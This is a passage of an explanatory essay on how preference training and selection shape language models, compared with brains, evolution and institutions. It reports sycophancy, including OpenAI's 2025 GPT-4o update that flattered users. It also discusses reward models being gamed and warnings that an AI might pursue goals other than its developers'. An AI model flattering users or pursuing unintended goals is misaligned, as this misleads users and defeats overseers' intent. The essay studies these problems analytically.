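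Finally, users decide what to keep using. Mitja Kara, writing for the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence in Munich, cites a review by Uysal and colleagues which found that human-like design consistently makes users more satisfied and trusting. In another study he cites, elderly patients kept to an exercise routine better when a sociable, human-like robot led it.

Companies notice such preferences. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, with GPT-5. Many users complained that the new model was cold. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers, and soon afterwards said it was making GPT-5 warmer.

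### How preference training changes the replies

A reward model gives each reply $y$ a score, $r(y)$. Training adjusts the scores so that they fit the raters' choices according to

$$P(a\text{ over }b)=\sigma\big(r(a)-r(b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a smooth version of the threshold function in McCulloch and Pitts's neuron. If two replies have the same score, raters should choose each half the time. If reply $a$ scores 3 points higher than reply $b$, raters should prefer $a$ about 95% of the time.

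The developer then trains the model to write replies that score well. With no other constraint, the model could drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. The usual objective therefore includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is the model as it was before this stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

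The KL term measures how far the new probabilities, $\pi$, have moved from the old ones, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how much that matters. (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses the same objective but uses $\beta$ for the inverse of this quantity.) The best possible solution is

$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Suppose a user writes that her cat has died, and the model has only two possible replies, one warm and one plain. The reference model gives the warm reply 10% of the time. If the warm reply scores 3 points higher and $\beta=1$, its weight becomes $0.1\times e^{3}\approx2.01$, while the plain reply keeps a weight of 0.9. The warm reply now appears $2.01/2.91\approx69\%$ of the time.

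A much weaker preference can have an even larger effect if the penalty is small. If raters prefer the warm reply only 60% of the time, its advantage is about 0.41 points. With $\beta=1$, the warm reply's share rises from 10% to only 14%, but with $\beta=0.1$ it rises to 87%. Preference training can therefore make a model give one kind of reply the great majority of the time, even when only a slight majority of raters prefer it.

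Selection can produce the same result without changing the model's weights. A developer can have the model write several replies and show the user only the one with the highest score. If 10% of replies are warm and warm replies always score higher than the rest, a user shown the best of 11 will see a warm one $1-0.9^{11}\approx69\%$ of the time.

The formula multiplies the reference model's probability for each reply, so a reply it would never give stays at zero. In practice, almost no reply has a probability of exactly zero, and strong training can make a very rare one common. Still, the model inherits its warm, human-like replies mostly from human text, and selection by human comfort determines how often users see them.

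### When people like to be agreed with

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* defines sycophancy as the tendency to endorse a user's false belief when the prompt reveals it. As with warm replies, if replies that agree with the user score higher on average, training will make agreement more common, even if raters don't like flattery itself. Agreement may score higher because people mistake it for accuracy.

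OpenAI saw this happen in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that praised almost anything users wrote, including obviously bad ideas. It began restoring the previous version three days later. OpenAI explained in May that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users in a small trial had liked the new version, though some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off.

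The developer's own account is unusually direct evidence of selection by users. But several changes went into the update together, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. The reaction also shows that comfort has limits, since users who enjoyed a flattering reply in the moment could still dislike an assistant that flattered everyone.

People flatter one another, so a sycophantic assistant is in one sense more human-like. But people usually flatter to get something, such as a promotion, while the assistant flatters because similar replies earned high scores in training, which doesn't show that it has a similar motive.

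### How people shape what an AI says about itself

Users bring their own ideas about what an AI is, and a model that is good at predicting text will tend to reflect those ideas in its replies. Someone who asks a chatbot whether it is afraid of being switched off is more likely to get a reply about fear than someone who asks it to explain how it works. Users post the more striking conversations online. Developers collect new training text from the internet, which can include these conversations, and the next model may learn from them to say that AI systems fear being switched off.

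People think of themselves as one continuous person in one body. This idea fits a language model badly, since the same model may be running in thousands of separate conversations. But human text is full of the idea and users find it easy to understand, so both inheritance from that text and selection for users' comfort favour it.

There is some evidence for this loop. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, assistants behaved like the AI systems described in their training text. In 2025 Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes acted as if it were in a fictional scenario from one of the company's safety experiments, because transcripts of the experiment were in its training data. Neither finding measures how much ordinary conversations shape later models. Some sense of self may also be convergent, since any system that makes long plans needs to keep track of what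 it has done and can do.

### Passing for human

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge tries to tell machines from people by exchanging written messages with them. The test directly measures how human a machine seems, and judges rely heavily on conversational style.

In *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) ran a public Turing test online. With the best prompt they tried, GPT-4 passed in 49.7% of games, compared with 66% for real people. ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that mostly turns the user's statements into questions, passed in 22%. Judges based their decisions mainly on linguistic style (35%) and on social and emotional traits (27%). Jones and Bergen (2024) reported a controlled experiment the next year in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. Participants talked to either a person or a machine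 for five minutes. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time and real people 67% of the time.

Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, then used Turing's original arrangement, in which the judge talks to a person and a machine at once and must say which is the person. They prompted some models to adopt the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. With this prompt, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time. Without it, the figures fell to 36% and 38%. Judges picked ELIZA 23% of the time, which shows that they could tell people from machines when the difference was large enough.

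The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's success without changing the model's weights, only by bringing out a manner the model could already produce. Judges took GPT-4.5 for the human over an actual human 73% of the time, well above the 50% we would expect if they couldn't tell the difference. Seeming human must therefore depend on something other than how much a system has in common with people.

These results also suggest that selecting AI for human comfort does not always make it seem human. An assistant's default manner, which developers have tuned to please, was much less convincing as human than a shy teenage persona that used slang. People evidently like some traits in an assistant that they would find suspicious in a stranger.

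### The mimicry argument

Biologists call a resemblance mimicry when it exists because of how an observer reacts to it. In *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) use this idea to ask what we can infer from an AI's human-like behaviour.

Mimicry involves a mimic, the model it resembles (not an AI model) and a receiver that reacts to the resemblance. Monarch butterflies are toxic, and birds learn to avoid their orange and black wings. Viceroy butterflies evolved similar wings, so birds avoid them too. The monarch is the model, the viceroy is the mimic and the bird is the receiver. The monarch's wing pattern, S1, indicates a hidden feature, F, which is toxicity. The viceroy has a similar pattern, S2, because of how birds react to the resemblance, so someone who knows this can't infer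 from a viceroy's wings that it is toxic.

When a person says "I'm so glad I could help", the words usually indicate goodwill. Raters are used to reading them that way, so they may prefer assistant replies that contain them, and training then makes the words more common. That preference would explain why an assistant writes them, whether or not it has anything like goodwill.

Schwitzgebel and Pober are mainly concerned with consciousness. They argue that a mimic's superficial features aren't normally enough to show that it has the underlying feature those features indicate in the thing it mimics. They also argue that an important class of AI systems mimic features that indicate consciousness in people, so we can't infer consciousness from those features alone. They don't conclude that these systems lack consciousness. In *AI and Consciousness*, a book-length manuscript, Schwitzgebel compares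 the situation to visiting a zoo whose keepers care only about appearances. A striped, horse-shaped animal there might be a zebra or a painted mule.

They think the mimicry comes mostly from the first stage of training. A model trained only to predict text would name a different capital of California if human texts did, even if the capital were the same, and it would keep its old answer if the capital changed but the texts didn't. This is a good test of what a model's answers depend on, but preference training fits their definition of mimicry better. Nobody reacts to a model's output while it learns to predict text, so receivers influence that stage only through the designers' plans. In preference training, receivers' reactions determine which replies the model learns to give.

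On this argument, a system's history affects whether its behavior is good evidence of consciousness. Schwitzgebel and Pober would assume by default that aliens who built spaceships and cooperated in complex ways were conscious, because it would be a strange coincidence if humans were among the few such creatures that were. They would not extend this assumption to a robot that behaved the same way if its makers had designed it to imitate people. *Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) objects that it is inconsistent to treat a perfect mimic differently from a person when all the empirical evidence about them is the same. But if we know how each came to behave that way, that history is part of the evidence, and it differs between them.

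### Where the mimicry argument runs out

A mimic may still have the hidden trait that its signal suggests. Viceroy butterflies may be toxic to some predators, and a parrot that copies its flock's call usually belongs to the flock. The argument removes one reason to believe that an AI is like us inside, but it isn't evidence that the AI is different.

It also weakens as receivers become harder to satisfy. Schwitzgebel and Pober point out that the obvious way for an organism to act reliably as if it had a long-term memory is to have one. An AI could get through a five-minute chat with a few vague remarks about the past, but fooling a colleague who worked with it every day for a year would be much harder. Eddy Nahmias raises convergent evolution in a comment on Schwitzgebel's *How the Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness Works* (2024). He says that a butterfly that evolved to mimic the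 monarch's poison as well as its wings would be poisonous, even if it used different chemistry. Selection for a convincing likeness could therefore cause real convergence, at least in abilities that are hard to fake.

Warmth is much easier to fake than memory. A person who tells an assistant about her dead cat can't quickly check whether it cares, so selection only favors saying the right words.

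Finally, the argument doesn't apply to systems whose behaviour has other causes. Schwitzgebel gives the example of AlphaGo, which became good at Go by playing against itself and was not designed to resemble a human player. The same goes for AlphaZero's grasp of king safety. Many recent language models are somewhere in between, because developers also reward them for correct answers. Schwitzgebel and Pober still attribute these models' human-like output mostly to imitation, but say the argument would not hold for a system trained mainly by succeeding or failing at real tasks.

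### How much a selected likeness is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula behind the malicious programmer example, also shows why selection weakens the evidence. Suppose an AI responds warmly to bad news, and we want to know whether it shares some underlying structure with people, such as whatever makes a kind person respond that way.

The figures below are illustrative, and both rows start from a probability of 0.3 that the structure is shared.

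| | Chance of warmth if the structure is shared | Chance of warmth if it is not | Probability of shared structure afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Nobody selected for warmth** | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.79 |
| **People selected for warmth** | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.32 |

In the first row, warmth is nine times as likely if the structure is shared than if it is not, so observing warmth is strong evidence and raises the probability of shared structure from 0.30 to $\frac{0.9\times0.3}{0.9\times0.3+0.1\times0.7}\approx0.79$. In the second row, training would have produced warmth in almost any case, so observing it raises the probability only from 0.30 to 0.32.

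More warm replies add little evidence. About 20 independent observations of the second kind would equal one of the first, and a thousand warm replies from one assistant are not independent, because the same training produced them all.

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) makes a similar point about pain. Nobody supposes that an animal showing signs of pain learned them by imitating other creatures in pain, but a language model learned to write about pain from people who had felt it. Chalmers (2023) suggests in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* that a model's description of consciousness would be stronger evidence if its training data contained nothing close to the subject. He also notes how easily people got language models to say they were not conscious. Such a denial is also very weak evidence if a developer trained the model to say that it has no feelings.

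The size of the discount should depend on how likely the feature would have been without shared structure. A feature that nobody selected and that doesn't appear in human text would keep its full value as evidence. Such features are hard to find in language models, but researchers can at least look at behaviour that raters had no reason to reward. For example, few raters care whether an assistant makes the same choices as undergraduates in psychology experiments.

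### A test with 208,021 people

Marcel Binz and colleagues, whose earlier work produced Centaur, have since collected a much larger set of psychology experiments called Psych-201. According to *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, it contains more than 25 million responses from 208,021 participants. In one experiment, people decided whether words such as "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" exist in English. The team gave language models the transcripts and measured the probability the models assigned to each participant's responses.

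The team used three families of open models: Qwen, Llama and Olmo. In almost every comparison, the base model predicted people better than a version of it with further training. The team reports the gap as Cohen's $d$, the average difference between two sets of scores divided by their typical spread. It averaged 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions, 0.14 for models trained to reason and 0.07 for models trained to handle images. Psychologists usually call 0.2 a small effect, so these differences are small, but they are very consistent.

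Among Qwen models trained to follow instructions, the gap grew from 0.02 in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models meanwhile became better at predicting people, so changes in post-training appear to have caused the growth.

Overconfidence can't fully explain why the post-trained models did worse. Further training may make models overconfident, and a model that always gives the most common answer will be badly wrong about everyone who answers differently. But such a model should still name the most common answer correctly, and the post-trained models also did worse when the team counted only how often their top choice was right.

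The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. A famous logic puzzle shows why it might be large for reasoning. Four cards show 3, 8, A and D, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a D always has a 3 on its other side? As Schwitzgebel (2025) explains in *AI Mimics and AI Children*, the answer is D and 8, and most people get it wrong. Suppose that 10% of people get it right. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 10% predicts them as well as possible, with an average penalty of 0.33 if we count all the wrong answers together. A model that has learned to give the right answer 95% of the time is better at logic but predicts people worse, with an average penalty of 2.70.

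A persona helped GPT-4.5 convince judges in the Turing test that it was a person, but personal details gave the models in this study almost no help in predicting what a particular person would do. The models received each participant's age, gender, nationality and other details in the form of a short interview. This hardly affected their predictions, with an effect between −0.02 and 0.02. The comparison is loose because the prompts differed from the one in the Turing test.

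The findings count against the idea that selection by human comfort makes models think more like people, but they don't refute the narrower idea that it makes them seem more human. Choosing between slot machines or judging whether "bunkpunk" is a word has little to do with a model's manner, and selection by comfort may favor a pleasing manner even in models that don't think like people.

The study also doesn't isolate selection by comfort. Training a model to reason or to handle images has little to do with what people find pleasant. Instruction training often does include human preferences, and the researchers suggest that optimising for user engagement makes models' language less like human language. But they didn't measure the effect of preference training by itself, and they tested no closed commercial models, whose developers may put more work into giving them a character. Olmo's developer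 publishes versions of some models from successive stages of post-training, so someone could measure how much the gap changes when preference training begins.

Whether post-training makes a model more or less human-like depends on what the training rewards. Centaur, which was trained on people's actual choices, predicted people better than its base model did on experiments it had not seen, with an effect of 0.28.

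### A manner that nobody has

Post-training also seems to make writing less human. In *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs*, Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave base models and their post-trained versions the openings of essays, news articles, stories and other texts written by people, then compared the models' continuations with how the original texts continued.

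The first test measured how often each text repeated runs of words found in a large collection of writing from before 2023. In all five kinds of text, the human continuations overlapped with the collection most and the post-trained models' continuations least. The second test used programs that try to detect AI writing. The most accurate one, Pangram, flagged 98.5% of the post-trained models' texts and 9.2% of the base models' texts.

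The detector figures probably exaggerate the difference. Detectors are usually trained on the output of released assistants, so they may recognise the assistant style but miss other ways text can differ from human writing. The overlap measure doesn't have this problem, though it favours any model that repeats familiar phrases. By both measures, post-training makes the writing less like people's.

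Raters apparently reward a polished style that few people use. Anand and colleagues mention hedging, affirming phrases and very regular structure. Any one of these would look normal in a polite person's letter, but a writer who used all of them every time would seem odd. The mathematics of preference training suggests how this could happen, since strong training can turn a slight preference for each feature into nearly constant use of all of them.

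Much of this manner may also be quite separate from the rest of what the model does. For each pair of models, the team subtracted the base model's average internal activity from the post-trained model's to get a single direction in the network. They then removed activity along that direction while the post-trained model was writing. For 8 of the 11 models, this cut the share of texts that Pangram flagged by 73 to 98 percentage points, and the texts the team examined still made sense. Removing random directions did not have this effect. Two of the models hardly changed, so the method doesn't work for every kind of post-training.

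The same technique could help test whether manner and cognition are separate. Researchers could remove the direction from a post-trained model and give it the experiments in Psych-201. If the model then wrote more like a person but predicted people's choices no better, that would be good evidence that the assistant's manner is separate from whatever makes a model's choices resemble ours.

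## How brains and AI systems are harnessed to a purpose

Developers want an AI assistant to be useful and do no harm, but they can't write those goals directly into its billions of weights. They have to choose training examples and rewards so that what the network learns serves that purpose.

Natural selection and AI training are both simple processes that have to harness a flexible learner to an end they can't communicate to it. Natural selection favours genes whose carriers leave many descendants, so the ability to learn is an advantage only if an animal learns things that help it do that. A young squirrel burying nuts in its first autumn has never seen a winter and knows nothing about genes, so something built into it must make burying nuts attractive.

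In 1991 David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated how evolution could do this. Their creatures lived in a simple world with food, obstacles and predators, and each had two neural networks. One controlled the creature's movements and learned throughout its life. The other rated the creature's situation, and the first network learned by using these ratings as rewards. The creature's genes fixed the rating network for life. In the early generations most of the ratings were bad, so a creature could learn to run straight at predators. Creatures whose ratings happened to favour food over predators left more offspring, so good rating networks spread.

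The simulated world never supplied a reward. Food became rewarding only because some creatures inherited a network that treated it as good.

### A learner and a teacher in one brain

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks the human brain has a similar arrangement. In *Two subsystems*, part of an online series he revised in January 2026, he divides the brain into a Learning Subsystem and a Steering Subsystem. The Learning Subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, hippocampus, striatum and cerebellum. He argues that it produces nothing useful until it has learned to. The Steering Subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, works from birth. It follows rules set by the genome, such as getting goosebumps in the cold, and sends rewards and other training signals to the Learning Subsystem.

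This would explain how similar brains acquire such different skills. The cortex of a squirrel and the cortex of a person may learn in much the same way, but the squirrel's brainstem rewards burying nuts and the person's rewards high social status. (Byrnes says this example is oversimplified.)

The rewards have to come long before the outcome that natural selection favours. An Asterisk essay about Byrnes's work points out that an animal that learned only from failing to survive would already be dead. Evolution produced many intermediate rewards, for things like food, warmth, play and company, that usually led to survival or offspring.

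The genome also can't attach a reward directly to the idea of having descendants. Byrnes explains in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* that if a person has that idea at all, it is stored in neurons that took on the role during the person's life, so the genome can't specify in advance which neurons those will be.

The same difficulty arises with birds of prey. A mouse runs away when a dark shape expands overhead. Its visual cortex may learn to recognise such shapes, but the neurons that do so may differ from one mouse to the next, so the genome can't connect them to the muscles for running. The reaction depends instead on the superior colliculus, a separate visual system in the brainstem that detects the shape without learning it. Byrnes therefore rejects the idea that having two visual systems is a clumsy accident of evolution.

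People also react strongly to things that no innate detector could recognise. A scientist who makes a mistake in front of a colleague she admires may feel ashamed, though nothing in the brainstem can identify a colleague. Byrnes explains such reactions with a set of circuits he calls Thought Assessors. Each receives input from many neurons in the Learning Subsystem and learns to predict one signal from the Steering Subsystem, such as the signal for crying. Connections that improve the prediction grow stronger, and the others fade. Eventually a thought alone can activate the assessor, and the Steering Subsystem can react to the assessor's output without identifying what the thought is about.

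Asterisk illustrates this with laughter. Babies laugh when they detect a slight sign of danger but are otherwise safe, as when someone tickles them. An assessor that learns to predict laughter will gradually respond to subtler mixtures of threat and safety, so years later the person may laugh at an awkward remark that a baby wouldn't understand.

### What neuroscientists dispute

Byrnes isn't sure how widely neuroscientists share his view, because few of them ask which parts of the brain learn from scratch. He expects support from computational neuroscientists such as Randall O'Reilly, and opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who think the cortex contains specialised innate modules. Other researchers compare evolution to the pretraining of a neural network, which would mean that a newborn's cortex already does useful things.

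In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) used neural networks to model how evolution might prepare a brain to learn faster. The journal assessed their evidence as incomplete. Even if they are right, their result need not contradict Byrnes's hypothesis, which allows for innate wiring and innate learning rules. The hypothesis rules out only a cortex that does something useful before it has learned anything.

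Newborns should provide a direct test, but their behavior is hard to interpret. A three-month-old has already been awake for about 4 million seconds, which is plenty of time to learn. Researchers have also argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out his tongue, or stick out their tongues at anything interesting, including flashing lights. In 2023 Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph argued that the cortex doesn't control a baby's movements at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond, which would fit Byrnes's account well.

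He also argues that the genome is too small to specify every neural connection. It holds less than a gigabyte of information, while the adult cerebellum contains about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals. Whatever receives the mixed signals must therefore learn what they mean. This is a strong argument against a detailed innate plan, but it doesn't rule out a coarse one that gives a newborn a useful start.

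Byrnes thinks both subsystems are at least half a billion years old. The division also sounds like the old theory of a "lizard brain" with newer layers on top, but he rejects that theory, which biologists have abandoned, because the earliest vertebrates already had the precursors of all its supposed layers.

The Thought Assessors are the most speculative part of Byrnes's theory, and according to Asterisk, his hypotheses about them are not fully worked out, either as biology or as algorithms. The evidence that the steering regions contain many specialised rules is stronger. In 2023 Fei Chen and colleagues found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Catherine Dulac's laboratory has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and drive mice to seek company. But a mouse can miss other mice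 without abstract concepts, so this finding doesn't show how an innate drive comes to respond to an idea.

### Prediction errors and dopamine

Researchers know much more about how rewards change behaviour. Ivan Pavlov showed that an animal will respond to a neutral signal if food regularly follows it. Learning takes more than the two occurring close together, although for a long time that seemed to be enough. In the 1960s Leon Kamin taught rats that one signal predicted an outcome, then presented a second signal along with the first. The rats learned almost nothing about the second signal, although the outcome followed it every time. Psychologists call this effect blocking. The rats already expected the outcome from the first signal, so there was no surprise to learn from.

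Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, trace how this finding led to a learning algorithm. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published a formula in which the amount an animal learns depends on how far the outcome differs from what it expected. In the 1980s the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto extended the idea to events that unfold over time. In their method, temporal difference learning, the error is

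$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s).$$

Here $s$ is the situation a moment ago, $s'$ is the situation now and $r$ is any reward in between. $V$ is the learner's estimate of how much reward will follow a situation, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A positive $\delta$ means things have turned out better than expected. The learner then adds $\alpha\delta$ to $V(s)$, where $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning.

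Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets a juice reward of 1, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\alpha=0.5$. All values start at 0. The value of waiting for the light stays at 0 because the monkey can't tell when the light will come on.

| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when juice is due | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First** | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Second** | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
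| **Third** | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| **After many trials** | 0.9 | 0 | 1 |
| **Juice withheld** | 0.9 | −1 | 0.5 |

In the second trial, the light already has a value of 0.5, so the error when it comes on is $0+0.9\times0.5-0=0.45$. When the juice arrives, the error is $1+0-0.5=0.5$. Over repeated trials, the error moves from the juice to the light, which lets an animal learn about early signs of a reward that comes much later.

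In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague reported that dopamine neurons in the midbrains of macaques follow this pattern closely. Between 55% and 80% of the neurons they recorded fired more when the monkey received an unexpected reward or saw a signal that predicted one. The neurons did not respond to a fully expected reward, and they fired less when an expected reward did not arrive. *A dopamine mechanism for reward maximization* (2024) describes timing that also fits the pattern. When a reward is delayed, activity dips at the moment the animal expected it and bursts when it arrives.

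Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues tested whether dopamine causes the learning. They repeated a blocking experiment in rats, but used light to activate the dopamine neurons when the expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about the second signal after all, so the artificial burst of dopamine evidently had the same effect as a surprising reward.

The formula does not describe all dopamine activity. Dudhabhate and Costa report that the match is clearest in neurons that run from one part of the midbrain to the nucleus accumbens, in the lower striatum. Even there, dopamine rises steadily as an animal approaches a reward it fully expects, although the formula gives an error of zero. A small change to how the model calculates value can explain this rise, but it is harder to explain why dopamine neurons respond when one reward replaces another of equal value, or why dopamine helps animals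 learn that two neutral signals go together. *Dopamine encodes deep network teaching signals for individual learning trajectories* (2025) found that dopamine signals in another part of the striatum reflected errors based only on the current stimulus, not on everything the animal could have used to predict the reward.

Cone, Clopath and Shouval (2024), in *Learning to express reward prediction error-like dopaminergic activity requires plastic representations of time*, object that earlier models of dopamine signalling gave each stimulus its own fixed set of timing signals, which would be impractical for a brain that meets countless stimuli. They propose a model in which the brain learns to represent time. There is strong evidence that dopamine signals some kind of prediction error, but describing it as a single error about a single value is probably too simple.

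This match between brains and algorithms is only partly independent convergence. Sutton and Barto built on research into animal learning, so it was unsurprising that their algorithm learned as animals do. But they didn't design it to fit the firing of dopamine neurons, so finding the same quantity there was a discovery. The algorithm also helped programs reach master level at backgammon, where the test was winning games rather than resembling animals. *A hardwired neural circuit for temporal difference learning* (2025) calls it a cornerstone of most real-world successes of reinforcement learning. The algorithm seems to be a good solution to the general problem of learning from delayed rewards, which gives some reason to expect other learners to find it too.

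### How developers harness a model

Developers of language models divide the work into parts that roughly correspond to Byrnes's. The later stages of training adjust the model's policy, which is its tendency to give one reply rather than another.

| Task | Brain, on Byrnes's account | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| **Learning about the world** | The cortex learns to predict what the senses will detect | In pretraining, the network learns to predict text |
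| **Judging behaviour** | The Steering Subsystem sends rewards, with help from Thought Assessors | A reward model scores replies, or a program checks answers |
| **Changing behaviour** | Actions that turn out better than expected become more likely | Training makes replies that score better than expected more likely |
| **Catching mistakes** | Pain and innate reflexes interrupt what the animal is doing | Filters, people and other models monitor what the system does |

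The closest parallel is between a Thought Assessor and a reward model. A Thought Assessor learns to predict the Steering Subsystem's reactions, much as a reward model learns to predict raters' choices. Both can then score cases that the Steering Subsystem or the raters never assessed.

Developers also train AI systems on surprise, and some methods for training language models calculate $\delta$ directly. To train R1, DeepSeek had the model write several answers to each question, then compared each answer's score with the group's average, which served as the expected score.

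People keep learning from hunger and pain throughout their lives, whereas a language model's weights usually stay fixed after release. Monitoring can still block a harmful reply, but the model won't learn from this unless its developer trains it again.

Bodily needs also limit how far an animal pursues any one reward. Dudhabhate and Costa cite evidence that when a particular reward loses its value to an animal, the dopamine response to it falls immediately. A reward model has no bodily needs, so if it scores flattery highly, the thousandth flattering reply can receive as high a score as the first.

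A language model also learns to imitate people before anyone rewards it. A baby starts with a few reflexes and strong innate drives, and those drives already reward or punish what it does as it learns to imitate people.

Social instincts may be the difference between brains and AI that matters most for alignment. Byrnes sorts possible drives into three groups: those that general intelligence needs, probably including curiosity; those that humans have but general intelligence doesn't need; and those that a programmer might invent. He puts compassion and guilt in the second group because some highly capable people seem to lack them. A sociopath, for example, can answer questions about justice correctly without wanting to be just. Byrnes expects AI to lack these instincts by default, because nobody yet knows how the brain produces them and developers can build capable systems without them.

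Byrnes is mainly concerned with future systems built more like brains. A language model may learn kind behaviour from human writing even if it has no counterpart to the instinct. Unlike genes, developers can also state their purpose in words, for example by having a model judge replies against written principles. But a model can understand a principle without acting on it, as the sociopath does.

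### How institutions harness people

Employers and governments also need capable people to serve purposes they can't spell out in full. A company's owners can't supervise every decision, so they reward some results with pay. Governments use the law to punish some kinds of harm. Reputation works rather like $V$, since it is other people's estimate of how someone will behave, which they revise when that person surprises them.

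Institutions work partly because people already want things. People care about a salary because they need to eat, and about their reputation because they feel shame. Most employees also do much that no contract could force them to do.

An AI system doesn't need to earn a living or fear prison. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that AI systems remain unconstrained by social norms and institutional structures. The law can still punish the company that built the system, and users can abandon it, but these pressures affect the system only through the changes its developers make in response.

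A badly chosen reward can defeat its own purpose even when the people being rewarded understand that purpose. Wells Fargo, an American bank, put heavy pressure on branch staff to sell more accounts, hoping to earn more from each customer. Staff knew what the bank wanted, but they opened accounts that customers had not asked for. In 2017 the bank estimated that up to 3.5 million accounts might have been unauthorised.

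### Whether evolution's harness worked

The evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller argues that evolution has already solved a problem very similar to AI alignment. Genes are much simpler and slower than the brains they help build, as people might be next to a superintelligent AI. Yet most animals serve their genes by eating, avoiding predators, finding mates and looking after their young.

Animals have many separate drives rather than a single drive to spread their genes, and Miller doubts that a single drive could work. An animal choosing a mate can't wait to see how many grandchildren result, for example, so it needs preferences that already favour healthy mates of its own species. He therefore advises AI researchers to break alignment into separate problems rather than look for one master reward. Asterisk mentions a related suggestion by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks.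 He takes hope from the maternal instinct, which lets a baby strongly influence a far more capable mother.

The animals alive today descend from evolution's successes, though, and Miller estimates that quadrillions of animals with worse drives died in the process. People can't risk failing that often with powerful AI. Byrnes replied that evolution solves every problem by trial and error, so the number of failures doesn't show how hard the problem would be for an engineer. That seems right, but it also weakens Miller's hopeful point, because evolution's success doesn't show that an engineer could succeed without those failures.

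Other writers use the same history to argue that the harness failed. People evolved to enjoy sweet foods because those foods were a good source of energy, but we now make sweeteners that provide almost none. Contraception similarly lets us enjoy sex without having children. Learning what natural selection favoured has not made people want it. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that a powerful AI might likewise understand exactly what its developers wanted and still pursue something else that training had happened to instil.

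The two sides are partly judging different things. Miller is thinking mostly of animals in conditions like those they evolved in, while the examples of failure come from people who have transformed their surroundings. Even for people the record is mixed. There are more than eight billion of us, but women in over half the world's countries now have too few children to replace the population.

Quintin Pope rejects evolution as evidence for either side, and *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* observes that he doesn't claim it supports his own view. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* (2023), he argues that prehistoric and modern people are separate training runs, rather than one trained system in two environments, because each person learns afresh from birth. For example, a modern person who loves diet cola learned to love it in a world that contained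 it.

Pope also thinks evolution works too differently from AI training. If a brain makes two small updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Most of what the brain learns dies with it. Developers adjust a network's weights directly and have no reason to copy this process. Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, points out that evolution specified reward circuits and learning rules, and that people's decisions come from what those rules teach them. Both would rather study how a person's values develop during a lifetime.

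This comparison is better for most purposes, because a person's learning and a network's training both adjust one learner directly. It is also more encouraging. Children whose innate rewards include nothing as abstract as fairness often grow up to care about fairness, and many people care deeply about dogs. But learning within a lifetime can also fail. Addictive drugs can raise dopamine even when nothing has gone better than expected. In the formula, this would add an amount to $\delta$ that learning could never cancel, so the drug's value would keep rising. Dudhabhate and Costa note that researchers still debate this explanation of addiction.

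Pope's argument also doesn't fully answer the sweetener example. An adult who has never had a sweetener will usually find the first taste pleasantly sweet. That reaction doesn't require a new training run, because it comes from an innate taste for sweetness that evolved before sweeteners existed, when sweet things nearly always contained energy.

The example is therefore more relevant to reward models than to the systems they train. A reward model, like the taste for sweetness, is shaped by a limited range of cases and then applied to others. A reply can score highly without having the qualities that raters valued, just as a sweetener can taste of sugar without providing its energy. The penalty for drift in preference training is there partly to prevent this, so we already know that it can happen to AI. The evolutionary example shows that the problem also occurs outside neural networks.

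### Similar harnesses, similar failures

The three kinds of harness have broadly converged. Natural selection, developers and employers all rely on quicker signals that usually accompany the result they favour or want, because the result comes too late or takes too much effort to check. Learning from prediction errors also seems useful to any system whose rewards are delayed. These similarities are only modest evidence of independent convergence, since people designed two of the three kinds of harness and borrowed some of the ideas from animals.

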